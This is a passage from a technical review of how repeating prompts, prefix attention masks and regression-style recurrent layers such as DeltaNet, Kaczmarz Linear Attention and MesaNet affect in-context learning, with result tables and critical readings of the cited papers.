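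Other results are less favourable. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that repeating only the question neither improved nor harmed performance on three question-answering datasets. This is to be expected if the repeated question comes after the passage, because the passage's tokens still cannot attend to it. In *PARTREP* (2026), full repetition raised the average accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by more than 1.6 points but lowered accuracy on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Repeating a small selection of tokens achieved nearly the same average gain without those losses, which the paper tentatively attributes to the shorter context.

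### Repetition in models with limited memory

Recurrent language models carry a fixed-size state from token to token instead of keeping every earlier token available. Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, argue that this makes these models sensitive to order. A model that reads a long document before the question has to store every fact that might matter, but if it reads the question first, it needs to store only the relevant one.

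They tested the argument with a task in which a model reads two sets and names the element common to both. Causal recurrent models did better when the smaller set came first, and the difference tended to be larger for models with small states. A version that processed the input in both directions was less sensitive to the order. Order effects can therefore arise from limited memory, without gradient descent on examples.

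In six natural-language tasks, they repeated the document and the question. The tasks require a model to extract information from a text or answer questions about it, and the prompts contain no solved examples. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent for models with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Model | Training tokens | Prompt once | Prompt twice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer++ | 50 billion | 47.8 | 57.8 | 10.0 |
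| Based | 50 billion | 40.3 | 51.8 | 11.5 |
| Mamba | 50 billion | 34.7 | 46.5 | 11.8 |
| GLA | 100 billion | 36.7 | 48.9 | 12.2 |
| Mamba-2 | 300 billion | 46.7 | 55.6 | 8.9 |

The paper reports an average gain of 11.0 points over "16 recurrent LMs", but its table lists 14 recurrent models and two transformers, and the 11.0 average includes all 16. The recurrent models gain 11.3 points on average and the transformers 9.3. Limited memory can therefore explain only a small part of the effect, because a transformer keeps all its earlier tokens and gains almost as much.

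The second reading helps because the tokens now have different vectors, computed from a context that includes the question and the whole document. A second sweep of online regression doesn't explain the improvement well either, because Based, GLA and Mamba-2 add each new association to their state without accounting for what the state already predicts. An exact second copy of every association would roughly double the state, but Based's linear attention normalises its output, so the output would stay the same.

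These experiments support the view that more context helps. The online account could be tested directly by repeating the examples given to a causal transformer trained on regression, with and without label noise. Another test would be to repeat a few-shot prompt for language models with full attention over the input, where the theory predicts no gain. Leviathan and colleagues list combining repetition with prefix models among their ideas for future work.

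### Opening the mask

The residual construction uses the same matrices under both masks. If the examples in a causal stack with these weights were allowed to attend to each other, the stack would therefore approach the least-squares solution without retraining. The only condition is that the step size be small enough for the prefix mask. The same change of mask would not affect the predictions of a stack that iterates on the query.

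Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each fine-tuned causally pretrained language models with a prefix mask, but only Zhang and colleagues, who trained for much longer, saw clear gains. If causal pretraining had produced something like the residual weights, one would expect a short adaptation to be enough. But neither experiment isolates learning from examples, so they do not test this prediction properly.

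Arora's group instead trained a recurrent model from scratch with the causal mask removed for the start of the input. Their JRT-RNN builds on the Based architecture. It applies linear attention in both directions to the first 1,024 tokens, using separate key and value matrices, and then continues causally. It is also trained to predict hidden tokens in the two-way part, where next-token prediction is not possible.

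On the same kind of text-extraction and question-answering tasks, JRT-RNN scored 42.9% on average with 360 million parameters, compared with 29.2% for the causal Based model and 43.4% for a transformer. With 1.3 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, JRT-RNN scored 49.5%, Based 42.6% and the transformer 51.4%. The architectures performed about equally well on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of general language understanding with short texts.

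Part of this improvement comes from repetition. Documents of 512 tokens don't fill the 1,024-token region, so Arora and colleagues filled the rest with a second copy of the text. They also report lower scores on these tests with blank padding instead. On one extraction task, the larger model drops from 86.7% to 75.8%. Using the blank-padding scores throughout would reduce the larger model's average lead over Based from 6.9 to about 4.9 points, and the smaller model's from 13.7 to about 10.

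The remaining gain from two-way attention is sizeable, although the new matrices and the changed training objective may account for some of it. As with repetition, the prompts contain no examples, so the gain is no evidence about whether the causal version was learning by online gradient descent.

### The cost of access to later examples

Both remedies give up some of the savings from caching. Suppose a user adds 40 examples one at a time and wants an answer after each. A causal model processes 40 examples in total. With a prefix mask, the model has to reprocess the whole prompt after every addition, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820. Repeating the prompt brings the total to 860, since the first copy can stay in the cache but the model has to reprocess the second each time.

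Repeating a prompt adds less overhead when the prompt does not grow. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so Leviathan and colleagues measured no increase in response time except in the Claude models on very long requests. They suggest keeping only the second copy in the cache, so that generating the answer would take no more computation than usual.

In a recurrent model, two-way attention takes less time than repeating the prompt. In Arora's measurements on prompts of 32,768 tokens, Based's causal attention took 4.5 milliseconds, the two-way version took 5.6, and the causal version with a repeated prompt took 9.0. An optimised softmax implementation took 107.8 milliseconds to process the prompt once.

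### Recurrent layers designed as online regression

In the theorem, online gradient descent appears only in the limit of many layers. Some recurrent layers instead take an online step at every token. They build on linear attention, which can add up the products of earlier tokens' values and keys in one matrix and multiply that matrix by the current query, so it does not need to store the tokens themselves.

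DeltaNet and its successor Gated DeltaNet treat this matrix as the weights of a regression. Each token supplies a key $\mathbf k_t$ as the input and a value $\mathbf v_t$ as the label, and the layer updates its weights by

$$\mathbf W_t=\alpha_t\mathbf W_{t-1}+\beta_t\bigl(\mathbf v_t-\alpha_t\mathbf W_{t-1}\mathbf k_t\bigr)\mathbf k_t^\top .$$

The bracketed term is the error on the current pair, and β is the step size. The factor α, between 0 and 1, makes old associations fade; the original DeltaNet has α = 1. The layer's output is $\mathbf W_t$ times the current query vector.

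This regression differs from the one in the prompt. Its keys and values are learned functions of single tokens, so the layer may be associating a name with a date, for instance, while the user's examples concern something else. Even if the layer performs an online update, the whole network may not learn a new task by online gradient descent.

Gated DeltaNet learns β as a number between 0 and 1. Zou, Ren and Liu (2026), in *Kaczmarz Linear Attention*, divide it by the squared length of the key:

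$$\beta_t=\frac{\eta_t}{\|\mathbf k_t\|^2+\varepsilon}.$$

η is the learned gate, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If η = 1, ε = 0 and there is no fading, this is exactly the step that links the causal fixed points. In practice the gate is below 1, so the layer corrects only part of the error. Unlike the constructed stack, which always takes the full step, this layer can learn to take a smaller one when the labels are noisy.

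They trained models with 400 million parameters on one billion tokens. The new layer reached a validation perplexity of 8.09, compared with 8.50 for Gated DeltaNet and 8.26 for DeltaNet. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.) In a recall test, the model reads pairs of tokens and must return the partner of each token it is asked about. On sequences eight times as long as those used in training, the new layer scored 73.8% and Gated DeltaNet scored 66.8%.

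These results are preliminary. Each pretraining run used a single random seed. A separate table lists perplexities of 40.0 and 43.8 for the two models at the training length of 4,096 tokens, and the paper doesn't explain why these differ from 8.09 and 8.50. The paper also reports that the new layer generates text 2.1 times as fast as Gated DeltaNet at long context. Changing one number per update should not make generation that much faster, so the implementations probably differ in other ways.

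The most informative result for the theory comes from removing the gate, which leaves the bare Kaczmarz step size:

| Step size | Recall at 8× length, % correct | Perplexity after 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gate divided by squared key length | 73.8 | 754 |
| One divided by squared key length | 77.7 | 3,810 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 66.8 | 747 |

The full step is the best of the three at recall and by far the worst at predicting text, as the theory of the noise floor would suggest. In the recall test, every key has one correct value, so fitting each pair exactly loses nothing. In ordinary text, similar keys precede many different values, and fitting the latest one exactly discards what the layer learned from the others.

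The numbers fit this interpretation but are weak evidence for it. Perplexities this high come from models at the very start of training. At that stage gated linear attention had the best score, 356, but it ended up behind the new layer in the main comparison. Another variant without the division by key length failed the recall test completely, while Gated DeltaNet, which has the same step size according to the paper's formula, scored 98.7% at the training length. Perhaps the Gated DeltaNet implementation already scales its keys to length 1. Its step size would then be practically the same as the new layer's, and something else would have to explain the difference between the two models.

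### Solving the regression at every token

A recurrent layer can also fit all the past pairs instead of correcting only the latest. In the layer that von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, developed, the weights at each token minimise the summed squared error over the whole sequence so far, plus a ridge penalty. The layer keeps two running matrices,

$$\mathbf G_t=\gamma_t\mathbf G_{t-1}+\beta_t\mathbf v_t\mathbf k_t^\top,\qquad
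\mathbf H_t=\gamma_t\mathbf H_{t-1}+\beta_t\mathbf k_t\mathbf k_t^\top ,$$

and its output for the query vector $\mathbf q_t$ is $\mathbf G_t(\mathbf H_t+\boldsymbol\Lambda)^{-1}\mathbf q_t$. The diagonal matrix **Λ** sets the penalty. The gates γ and β let the layer forget old pairs and give new ones more or less weight. With both gates at 1, **G** and **H** correspond to $\mathbf y\mathbf X^\top$ and $\mathbf X\mathbf X^\top$, and the output is the ridge regression prediction. The layer remains strictly causal, so it is a further example of a causal model that does not learn online.

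To avoid inverting a matrix, the layer computes $(\mathbf H_t+\boldsymbol\Lambda)^{-1}\mathbf q_t$ with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver that usually needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. This is the same approach as iterating on the query in a stack of causal attention layers, except that all the iterations happen inside one layer.

von Oswald and colleagues compared the layer with others in models of the same size, trained on the same data in the same order, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. At one billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, validation perplexity was 10.83 for MesaNet, 10.89 for Gated DeltaNet and 11.01 for DeltaNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three groups of tasks.

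| Model | Reasoning over longer texts | Recall from the text | Unscrambling words, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 43.9 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Transformer | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

The exact solver beats both online layers in every column, as the theory suggests, but mostly by small margins. The last column is the most relevant because it is the only one that tests learning from examples in the prompt. MesaNet's lead there is small in absolute terms, and at 400 million parameters it was almost nil (MesaNet and Gated DeltaNet both scored 6.2%). On translation with 50 examples, those smaller models scored 3.8 and 3.0 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the transformer scored 5.9.

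The margins may be small partly because many heads do not pose a difficult regression problem. In almost every layer, the condition number of $\mathbf H_t+\boldsymbol\Lambda$ was large and grew along the sequence for some heads but stayed low for others. When the condition number is close to 1, the matrix is nearly a multiple of the identity, so solving the system only rescales the query and plain linear attention would do about as well. Only one or two heads per layer needed more solver steps as the sequence grew.

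An exact fit also doesn't remove the limit on memory. The transformer scores more than ten points higher on recall because it can attend to any earlier token, whereas MesaNet has to summarise the past in matrices of fixed size. The table compares only whole networks and doesn't show which algorithm the transformer uses.

The better fit needs more computation. With *k* solver steps, the layer performs roughly *k* times as many operations as gated linear attention, and the main experiments used 30 steps. Stopping the solver once the error was small enough reduced the average to about nine steps with no loss in performance. Cutting the number of steps equally everywhere made predictions worse, especially late in the sequence. The extra matrix adds less than 1% to the total memory for the model's parameters and state.

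Comparing MesaNet with DeltaNet could also give a cleaner test of why repeating examples helps. According to the MesaNet paper, DeltaNet generally has to process an association several times to store it accurately, while the MesaNet layer can store it the first time. If repetition helps by giving an online learner a second pass over the examples, DeltaNet should gain more than MesaNet. If it helps only by letting tokens access later text, the two should gain about equally.
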